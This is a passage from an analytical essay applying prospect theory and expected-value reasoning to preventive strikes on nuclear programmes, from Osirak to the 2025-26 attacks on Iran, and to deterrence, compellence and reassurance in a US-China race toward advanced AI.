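On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five bombs, and "this country and this people would have been lost". His account did not allow for the possibility that Iraq would fail to build the bombs or would never use them.

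Begin said this after the raid, when he had to justify it, so it is weak evidence of how he saw the odds beforehand. Israel's approach to Iran in 1977 about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites is better evidence of long-standing concern. The opposition leader, Shimon Peres, disagreed with Begin and urged him not to attack.

The raid seemed to carry little risk compared with the danger Begin described. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq's programme had one main choke point and that Iraq was not on the verge of building a weapon. Iraq was also at war with Iran, so it had little to spare for a second war. Iran had bombed Osirak the previous September but done only minor damage. The Israeli attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

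When the stakes are this high, a strike can have the higher expected value even if the danger is fairly unlikely. Suppose an Iraqi bomb would be a loss of 100, and a raid would halve its probability but would itself bring a loss of 5. The raid then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a bomb without it is above 10 per cent. Begin might therefore have exaggerated the danger several times over and still have chosen the option with the higher expected value.

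Domestic politics complicates the case further, because he faced an election three weeks later and his party had trailed badly in the polls early in the year. Like Carter in 1980, he had both a national and a personal loss to avoid.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

The North Korean crisis began when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. North Korea responded to demands for special inspections by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had thought the programme dangerous and "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

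If Perry's recollection is accurate, this is the clearest statement of a willingness to gamble in any of the four cases. But he gave no odds for war or for what North Korea would do with a bomb, so there is no way to tell whether the risk was larger than expected value would justify. He was also speaking after the crisis had ended without war, when officials lose nothing by sounding resolute.

The main deterrent was the danger to Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Even a strike that destroyed every target at the Yongbyon nuclear complex could have started a war that killed enormous numbers of South Koreans. Fuhrmann lists the expected military consequences as one reason the United States did not attack.

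The administration also found a third option. Former president Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped restart negotiations, and that autumn the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. The deal halted the crisis for some years but did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. People in the lottery experiments are given only two options, whereas a leader who dislikes both can look for a third and should be especially keen to find one.

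### Israel, the United States and Iran since June 2025

Benjamin Netanyahu had used Begin's language about Iran for years, promising never to let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation". On 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites. Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within a year, or even months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The United States nevertheless bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran retaliated with missiles against Israel and, after giving warning, against an American base in Qatar. The war lasted twelve days.

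Here too the attackers had reason to think retaliation would be bearable. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and had damaged Iranian air defences the year before. This timing is awkward for loss framing because Israel attacked when the military balance had moved in its favour, although Iran's enrichment was advancing. An analyst could place Netanyahu in the domain of losses by citing Iran's centrifuges or the Hamas attack of October 2023, or in the domain of gains by citing Hezbollah's defeat.

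The American strikes had not ended the programme, although President Trump said they had "obliterated" it. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country could account for its enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again, on a far larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Retaliation was much worse this time. Iran fired on American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a global fuel crisis. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both broke down, and the war is now in its tenth month. By November the Pentagon estimated its own spending on the war at 48.3 billion dollars. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, partly because the war had raised prices.

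The state of the programme is still uncertain. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that experts thought the main sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. In September, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (International Business Times, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces*, 2026). In November, the agency said it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). A stockpile of 441 kilograms was in question, and International Business Times reported that Iranian officials rejected sending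 enriched uranium abroad while Trump saw no need for a nuclear deal. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief said that there were no inspectors in the country and that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged installations (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster, and the Iranian government has a strong incentive to sound confident.

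The second attack is harder to explain than the first. If the first attack really had obliterated the programme, there was less left to fear. Success may have moved the reference point. Leaders who had come to regard an Iran without a nuclear programme as normal would see any rebuilding as a new loss, as Jervis and Levy's claim that people adapt quickly to gains would predict. An explanation based on expected value is simpler. Iran's mild response in June 2025 may have convinced the attackers that another strike would bring little retaliation, and huge protests in Iran had made its government look weak.

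The 2026 war is also not a clean test of any claim about nuclear programmes, because American officials gave many other reasons for it, including regime change, Iran's missiles and its oil. Critics suggested a domestic motive as well, since Trump's approval ratings had been falling. But the sequence shows how wrong it can be to judge that failure is bearable. The two attacks were eight months apart, which also shows how soon a strike that only buys time can leave the attacker facing the same choice.

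### Why leaders facing the same programme differ

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, argues that leaders' beliefs explain much of this variation. In an earlier article, reviewed by Volpe (2018), she found that some leaders who faced a looming nuclear rival did not even consider a preventive attack, which suggests that a shift of power alone does not produce one. Leaders take office with settled views about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and how well deterrence works, and these views influence whether they consider force.

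Whitlark (2021) uses archival records to test this in *All options on the table*. The book compares how five American presidents, from Kennedy to George W. Bush, dealt with China, Iraq and North Korea, and also covers Israeli prime ministers, including Begin. According to an account of the research from Georgia Tech, her university, Israeli leaders have wide latitude in such matters, so their beliefs strongly influence what they decide.

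Her approach avoids the worst of the circularity in loss-framing explanations because it relies on what leaders believed before they faced the decision. It also competes with those explanations, because a leader who expects deterrence to fail has more to fear from waiting and so has more reason to strike, even without loss framing. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have differed more in their beliefs than in their reference points, since both began from the same American position in Asia.

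The two explanations overlap, though, because a president who trusts deterrence may not see a rival's bomb as a loss. To tell them apart, a historian would need a leader whose beliefs about nuclear weapons stayed the same while the country's position got worse. If that leader then became readier to attack at the same odds, a change in beliefs could not be the reason.

The Syrian reactor at al Kibar is a useful comparison because two leaders considered attacking it in 2007. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert of Israel asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily straightforward but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would bring "severe blowback". Olmert ordered an Israeli strike that September, and few governments condemned it.

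Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier, so a general reluctance to use force is a poor explanation for his restraint. The reactor was a much greater danger to Israel than to the United States, which fits expected value and prospect theory equally well.

### Where failure looked bearable

Attacks did tend to come where leaders could expect to survive a failure, as the table shows.

| Decision | Loss they described | How likely they thought it | Retaliation they feared | What they did |
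|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A weaker American position in Asia | The bomb near-certain, serious harm doubtful by 1964 | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases, wider war | Let China test |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National extinction | Begin spoke as if it were certain | Limited, with Iraq at war with Iran | Bombed the reactor |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | A dangerous nuclear state | No odds on record | A second Korean war | Made a deal |
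| Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025 | For Israel, annihilation | Netanyahu thought a bomb possible within months, American agencies did not | Missiles at Israel and American bases | Bombed the nuclear sites |

Other cases also fit. Syria was in no position to fight Israel in 2007. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks the attack might well have led to war between India and Pakistan.

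Prospect theory predicts this pattern if we include the caution it expects when failure could be catastrophic. But expected value theory also predicts it, because a war on the Korean peninsula would be enormously destructive. The cases also include no clear example of a leader who attacked knowing the odds were bad, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Begin and Netanyahu both seem to have believed their strikes would work.

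The relative strength of the two sides suggests that these decisions follow expected value. *Unfair fights*, a study based on bargaining models of war, found that preventive conflict is more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger than the rising state, because fighting a weak opponent costs less and has a more certain outcome. It also found that rising states about to reach parity, which many theorists have considered the most dangerous, are not especially likely targets. If desperation drove these decisions, one would expect more attacks by states that were weak and falling behind. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona plant after the Osirak raid, but it needed help that Iraq and the Soviet Union would not give.

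President Johnson's decision not to strike China's nuclear programme in 1964 is compatible with loss framing, even though a Chinese test was almost certain. Robert Johnson estimated that a strike would delay the programme by four or five years, so even a successful one would have removed only part of the loss. Suppose the Chinese bomb was a certain loss of 100, a successful strike would reduce this to 67 by postponing it, and a failed strike would lead to a war with a loss of 300. Expected value favours attacking if the chance of failure is below about 14 per cent. A leader who sees all these outcomes as losses would attack only if it were below 8 or 9 per cent, on either the 1992 or the 2025 estimates.

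The same calculation makes the attacks on Iran a little more surprising, because they too could only delay the programme. Perhaps the attackers thought the delay would be long, or hoped that the government would fall before the delay ended. In either case, a successful strike would have seemed to them to remove the danger completely.

### Where AI projects differ

Israel could cripple the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by destroying one building in each country. Iran had at least six important sites, which Fuhrmann thought would substantially lower an attacker's chance of success. Even a single critical site can take several attempts to disable. In the Second World War the Allies needed a series of raids to stop heavy water from a Norwegian plant reaching Germany's atomic project. The first, by British commandos in 1942, failed. The plant lost a few months' production after a heavy air raid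 in 1943, and saboteurs finally sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water away.

A large AI project has more targets than Iran's nuclear programme, and its most valuable product is easier to move. Iran's missing uranium is comparable, because bombing an enrichment plant does nothing to material that has already left it. A trained AI model is a file that its owners can copy to several places, so it might survive the destruction of the data centre. The attack would still reduce the computing power available to run the model and train the next one, but an attacker could rarely count on a strike to remove the whole loss.

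Thresholds are also less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a government trying to stop a rival just before AGI would have no equivalent of a test tower to photograph. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and there are earlier deadlines, such as the start-up of a reactor. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it began operating. Even with such markers, American intelligence misjudged China badly. In August 1964 CIA analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. They assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, which was in fact a fuel plant, and thought that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule when it had already made what the bomb needed. A commando raid that destroyed only Baotou would have risked a war without removing China's source of bomb fuel.

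Private companies own most leading AI projects, but civilian status has not protected nuclear facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and was widely criticised because the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr power station while it was still under construction. A data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers, including some in the attacker's own country, so the harm from bombing it is harder to contain. But civilian ownership might help an attacker, since a government may find it easier to play down sabotage of a company than an attack on a military base.

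By far the largest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. None of the four peacetime attacks in Fuhrmann's survey targeted a nuclear-armed state. The survey's only attack on such a state's programme took place during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona that landed far from it. The nearest precedent for a strike between nuclear powers is the Soviet threat to attack China's nuclear facilities in August 1969, when the two countries were already fighting on their border and China had only a small arsenal. The Soviet Union never carried out the threat, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it intended to.

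## Whether the rival believes the threat

Loss framing could make leaders more willing to strike without making their threats more effective. A threat deters only if the rival believes it, and the rival may overlook how the other side's leaders feel about losing when it judges whether they will follow through. If the rival's leaders already think of AGI as theirs, they too may see stopping as a loss and risk continuing despite the threat.

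### The gap between resolve and belief

Suppose the rival gains 60 if it presses on with its project and nobody attacks, and loses 140 if the threatener strikes. Stopping brings neither a gain nor a loss. If $s$ is the rival's estimate of the chance of a strike, and it follows expected value, it presses on when

$$60(1-s) > 140s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < 0.30.$$

Suppose that pressing on gains the rival 60 if there is no strike and loses it 140 if there is one. The rival's analysts assume that the threatener also calculates expected values, and they put the chance of a strike at 20 per cent. Pressing on then seems to be worth 48 − 28 = 20, so the rival continues. But if the threatener's leaders see a foreign AGI as a certain loss of power, and this raises the true chance to 45 per cent, pressing on is really worth 33 − 63 = −30. The rival should have stopped, and its opponent's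 resolve will probably surprise it.

| Rival's estimate | True chance if it presses on | What the rival does | Resulting chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Presses on | 20% |
| 20% | 45% | Presses on | 45% |
| 45% | 45% | Stops | 0 |
| 45% | 20% | Stops | 0 |

Loss framing more than doubles the chance of a strike if the rival overlooks it, but prevents the strike if the rival recognises it. In the last row, the threatener is not loss-framed, but the rival wrongly believes it is and stops.

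The rival can be deterred even if it is unsure how its opponent's leaders see their position. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they see themselves as facing a loss, its overall estimate of the chance of a strike reaches 30 per cent, the point at which continuing its AI project is no longer worthwhile. This does require its analysts to consider the possibility that the leaders see their position that way.

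A government cannot convince a rival of its resolve just by announcing it, because a bluffing government would make the same announcement. It could do something costly that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. That is harder with a cyberattack, because revealing access to a rival's data centre helps the rival block it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with milder interventions and escalating, so that each one shows a willingness to go further. This could make the threat more believable, but each intervention also harms the rival, which may want to retaliate.

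A credible threat requires the ability to strike as well as the willingness. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival that agrees with him may recognise that its opponent is desperate enough to strike and still dismiss the threat.

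### Why a rival might misjudge its opponent

People in a calm state find it hard to predict how someone frightened or angry will behave. *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making* (Knopf, Harrington and Pomper, 2016) summarises a workshop at which the behavioural economist George Loewenstein discussed these "hot-cold empathy gaps". People project their present feelings onto the future, which is why hungry shoppers buy too much food, and they are even worse at imagining someone else's feelings. In an AI race, the leading state's officials are likely to be calmer than their rivals, and they would have to predict how people who think they are about to lose will react.

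The United States made a related mistake before the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders assumed that putting missiles in Cuba was too risky for the Soviet Union to try. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, reviews the work of the political scientist Alexander George, who studied such failures with Richard Smoke. George and Smoke thought the Americans had understood how much Moscow wanted to act, but had not imagined how Soviet leaders could convince themselves that they could control the risk. A government judging whether its rival would attack a data centre could make the same mistake if it considered only a missile strike while the rival was planning sabotage whose risks it expected to control.

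George and Smoke found a different mistake in Korea in 1950. China entered the war to prevent a hostile regime on its border, and the United States had underestimated how strongly China felt about this. Knopf and his co-authors conclude from the research on losses that when a state looks aggressive, others should ask whether it thinks it is preventing or reversing a loss. Asking this would make a government less likely to assume that a desperate opponent is bluffing.

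In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) warns that rulers with few institutional checks tend to surround themselves with loyalists who seldom contradict them. Such a ruler may never hear that a threat is serious. McDermott also explains that overconfidence is hard to correct in this field because nuclear confrontations and untested military technologies provide very few cases to learn from. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are good at predicting rain because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. The rival's 20 per cent estimate would be a guess, and its leaders could easily trust it too much.

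A vague threat might deter better than a precise one if nobody can calculate the odds. Levy cites experiments in which people preferred betting on known probabilities to betting on unknown ones. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar case for ambiguity. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

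In nearly all the historical cases that George and Smoke studied, the challenger tried to satisfy itself before acting that it could calculate and control the risks. A rival can also work around a clear threat. During the Cold War, the Western allies made it plain that a military attack on Berlin would bring a major response, so the Soviet Union put pressure on the city by other means, including a wall. A government threatened over fully autonomous AI research could likewise keep a few people to approve the machines' decisions and insist that it had not crossed the line.

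### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is the use of threats to stop someone from starting something. Compellence, a term from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is the use of threats to make them act, for instance by stopping or undoing what they have begun. Schelling thought compellence was harder, and Levy argues that prospect theory explains why. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat forgoes a possible gain, whereas one that gives in to a compellent threat accepts a loss, and people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains.

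In the opening model, a rival that has not begun its project and measures gains and losses from its position without AGI could gain 60 or lose 140 by going ahead. On the 1992 estimates, loss aversion would lead it to go ahead only if the chance of a strike were below about 9 per cent.

Suppose the rival has been building for years, expects to succeed and already counts the benefits of AGI as its own. Stopping would be a sure loss of 60, and a strike would leave it 200 below its reference point. It will keep building unless it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 33 per cent, or 40 per cent on the 2025 averages. A 20 per cent chance would have deterred it from starting, but isn't enough to make it stop.

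The same calculation shows how large the threatened harm would have to be. The next table uses the 1992 estimates and measures harm relative to the rival's position without AGI.

| Chance of a strike | Harm needed under expected value | If the rival sees AGI as a gain | If the rival already counts AGI as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 63 | 221 |
| 45% | 73 | 25 | 100 |

In both rows, the threatener needs to threaten at least three and a half times as much harm to stop a rival that already counts AGI as its own as to stop one that doesn't. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, a 2004 article that draws on experimental findings, also concludes that deterrence is easier than compellence. Expected utility theory predicts no difference between comparable cases unless some outside factor produces one. The article finds that deterrence takes less effort than expected and compellence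 more, and that the relative effort deterrence requires falls substantially as the stakes and the threatened harm grow. The table shows the same for deterrence taking less effort, but compellence is harder than expected value predicts only in the second row. At 20 per cent it is slightly easier, because people give an unlikely loss too much weight.

A threatener therefore has a strong reason to act early. A warning against an intelligence recursion is deterrence until a state starts one, after which it becomes compellence. The distinction may be less clear in practice, since a government that has promised its public victory in the AI race could see giving up a recursion as a loss even before starting one. Levy similarly argues that leaders who are contemplating an aggressive policy because they are in trouble at home may see an attempt to deter them as imposing a loss.

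A smaller demand would also help. George advised governments to ask only for what their vital interests require and to combine threats with inducements. Levy's example of a successful coercer is Hitler, whose demands before the invasion of Poland were each specific and limited, so none gave Britain and France enough reason to fight. A state worried about a rival's AI project could ask the rival to suspend automated research rather than close its laboratories, and offer to suspend its own, so that the rival would have less to lose by complying.

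A threat can also fail because it angers the target. Knopf and his co-authors expect threats that cause anger to backfire more often than threats that cause fear. People judge fairness in their own favour, so a threat that looks like legitimate defence to one side may look like an injustice to the other. In the debate over MAIM, Rehman and his co-authors called threats to sabotage another state's AI "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. Two governments could disagree in the same way, and each would then feel entitled to resist.

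### Models of two-sided bargaining

Political scientists have put prospect theory into formal models of deterrence, with mixed results. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) kept the incentives of three standard deterrence games but replaced the rational players with ones who behave as prospect theory predicts. In the new model, deterrence succeeded under different conditions, and some of the causes of failure conflicted with the conventional view.

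Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, tested claims about when states take risks, such as the claim that states in decline gamble and satisfied ones don't. They modelled a challenger whose position is getting worse and who is unsure how the defender will respond, and found that the usual claims were false under some conditions. To predict what the challenger will do, an analyst also needs to know how it values the status quo relative to the other major outcomes.

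The earlier strike calculations show why those relative values matter. A challenger that will lose 20 if it does nothing, and 200 if it acts and the defender resists, is in decline and in the domain of losses. Yet on the 1992 estimates it is more cautious than it would be if it maximized expected value, because a fight would be ten times as bad as the decline.

*Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* (2007) combined prospect theory with a standard model in which states bargain to avoid war. It considered reference points based on power, equity and versions of the status quo, as well as an extreme one in which a state wants everything. The result depended on the combination of both states' reference points, and bargaining could fail even when each side knew everything about the other.

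In a simple example, two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would take 5 from each. War is worth 45 to each on average, so a state that goes by expected value would accept any share of at least 45. If each state measures gains and losses from an equal share of 50, prospect theory with the 1992 estimates makes agreement easier, since either would accept as little as 36. But if each measures from having all 100, every settlement is a loss, and neither will accept less than about 53. Their demands then add up to 106, more than the 100 available, so they fight. A race in which both governments have convinced themselves that the winner takes everything resembles the second case.

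Expected losses can also make the weaker side more willing to resist, which Movsisyan (2021) calls "reactive resolve" in the dissertation *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*. Standard models predict that a weaker state will make concessions in line with the balance of power. Movsisyan argues that a state that expects to lose power accepts more risk and gives more weight to the future, so it may fight instead. Movsisyan traces this mechanism through four cases, including Athens' ultimatum to Melos and the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan, and rejects the idea that nuclear superiority wins crises. If Movsisyan is right, a threatener with a great military advantage can't assume that its rival will stop an AI project when told to. Four selected cases are limited evidence, though, and a weak state may also fight because it doubts that concessions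 would satisfy the stronger one.

These models leave the ordinary theory of deterrence largely intact. Sörenson (2024), in *Prospects of Deterrence*, applied prospect theory to a central deterrence game and found that the probabilities changed but the general dynamics did not. He treats prospect theory as a complement to the standard assumptions. In the opening model, too, the rival stops if it thinks a strike is likely enough, whatever its reference point. Prospect theory changes only how likely the strike has to be.

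### After a strike

A strike would put the victim's leaders in the domain of losses, even if they had been comfortably ahead before it. People adjust slowly to losses, so a government that had just lost its main data centres would probably still use its position before the strike as its reference point.

Whether this makes retaliation more likely depends on how much retaliation can recover. As with a first strike, loss framing adds most to a leader's willingness to gamble if success would restore everything. Retaliation can't rebuild a data centre, but it might recover part of the loss by restoring the country's prestige and discouraging further attacks. If success would recover only half of the loss and failure would double it, loss framing adds almost nothing.

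Anger may matter more than loss framing at this point. McDermott lists the desire for vengeance among the psychological forces that endanger nuclear stability, and someone who wants revenge may value the attacker's suffering even if it recovers none of what was lost. Public opinion could push in the same direction, but later work by Berejikian qualifies the common worry that the public's attitude to risk is fixed. A government that wanted to avoid a wider war might therefore win support for restraint, for example by emphasising that the researchers and trained models had survived.

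The prospect of retaliation should discourage a first strike, and Mazarr wants states to preserve many ways to retaliate so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. But Levy thinks coercion is unlikely to work against a state that turns to preventive war because it expects a shift in power to bring future losses. The earlier calculations only partly support this, because loss-framed leaders may become more cautious when failure could be catastrophic. In those calculations, a desperate attacker is most likely to disregard retaliation when it is moderate.

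### Making the rival's success less frightening

All these dangers shrink if the trailing state has less to fear. Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, meaning that it convince its adversaries it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-peer would be extremely damaging even for the winner.

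Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a strike. Suppose Chinese leaders are 97 per cent sure of each of three things: that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would get it, and that Washington would then use it against China's survival. They would put the chance of disaster at about 91 per cent. If American measures lowered only their belief about Washington's intentions, to 80 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 75 per cent. In the earlier example of a strike that halves the chance of a loss but doubles its size, leaders who fit the 1992 estimates would prefer the strike at 91 per cent but not at 75. Leaders who fit the 2025 averages would still narrowly prefer it at 75, because they favour the strike whenever the chance of disaster is above 73 per cent.

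Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to such reassurance, one of which they call the power shift problem. A promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger, when penalties that look severe today may seem trivial. Suppose breaking a promise would do 40 units of damage to America's reputation, but exploiting its advantage would bring a gain of 100 units. A calculating adversary would expect the United States to break the promise. The damage might also be smaller than it looks now, because American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries may no longer have the power to punish the United States.

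The power shift also rules out one of the usual ways to prove sincerity, spending money that a dishonest state would not. A restrained United States and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack while finishing their AI. The aggressive one would want to avoid it more, because it expects to dominate the world afterwards. It would therefore match any sum the restrained one was willing to spend, so a rival could not tell them apart by their spending.

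The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that what the United States wants may change, whereas standard models of signalling assume that a state's basic intentions stay fixed. Presidents leave office, and the same officials may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. An adversary could believe that an American promise is sincere and still doubt that the next administration, or even the same one with far more power, would keep it.

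Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many measures. Some are fairly conventional:

- regular diplomacy, which would give adversaries fresh evidence of American intentions as circumstances change
- appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty
- writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave
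- giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action

Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests, and an adversary would have trouble verifying that no unrestricted system existed in secret. Announcing special rules for AI-designed weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest regard their stronger proposals as speculative. In one, the United States would keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a loss of reputation, this penalty would not depend on voters or allies. But it would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back. Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response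 to an attack. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

Mazarr's proposed assurances include a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He wants Washington to make this official doctrine, backed by transparency. The two countries could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he also calls for better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller similarly propose that the United States develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A state that could withstand those forces would have less to lose if its rival got ahead, and so less reason to strike under either theory.

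A pledge not to strike could nevertheless widen the gap between the actual chance of a strike and the rival's estimate of it. Loewenstein's research suggests that people also mispredict their own future feelings, so a government could make the pledge sincerely while calm and break it when defeat seemed close. In the opening model, the pledge might lower the rival's estimate from 20 per cent to 10 while the true chance in a crisis remained at 45. The rival would then press on with even more confidence. A pledge is safest when paired with measures that make the feared defeat less likely or less severe.

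Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises about how a state would use superintelligence could reassure anyone. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Patell and Guest answer that this ignores the possibility of cultivating trust. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection is strong against bare promises and in the extreme case where American dominance is certain, which Patell and Guest also consider very difficult. It is weaker while adversaries remain unsure what AI can do and who will reach superintelligence first, because some extra confidence may be enough to keep them from attacking.

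MAIM itself depends on a promise because, as Levy points out, a threat to punish an action needs at least an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the other side refrains. A rival must believe that stopping its most dangerous research will also stop the sabotage. If it expects the attacks to continue until its whole AI industry is in ruins, it has no reason to comply, however credible the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verification will eventually make agreements enforceable, but inspectors could confirm only that the rival had stopped. The rival would still have to trust the state that had threatened it.
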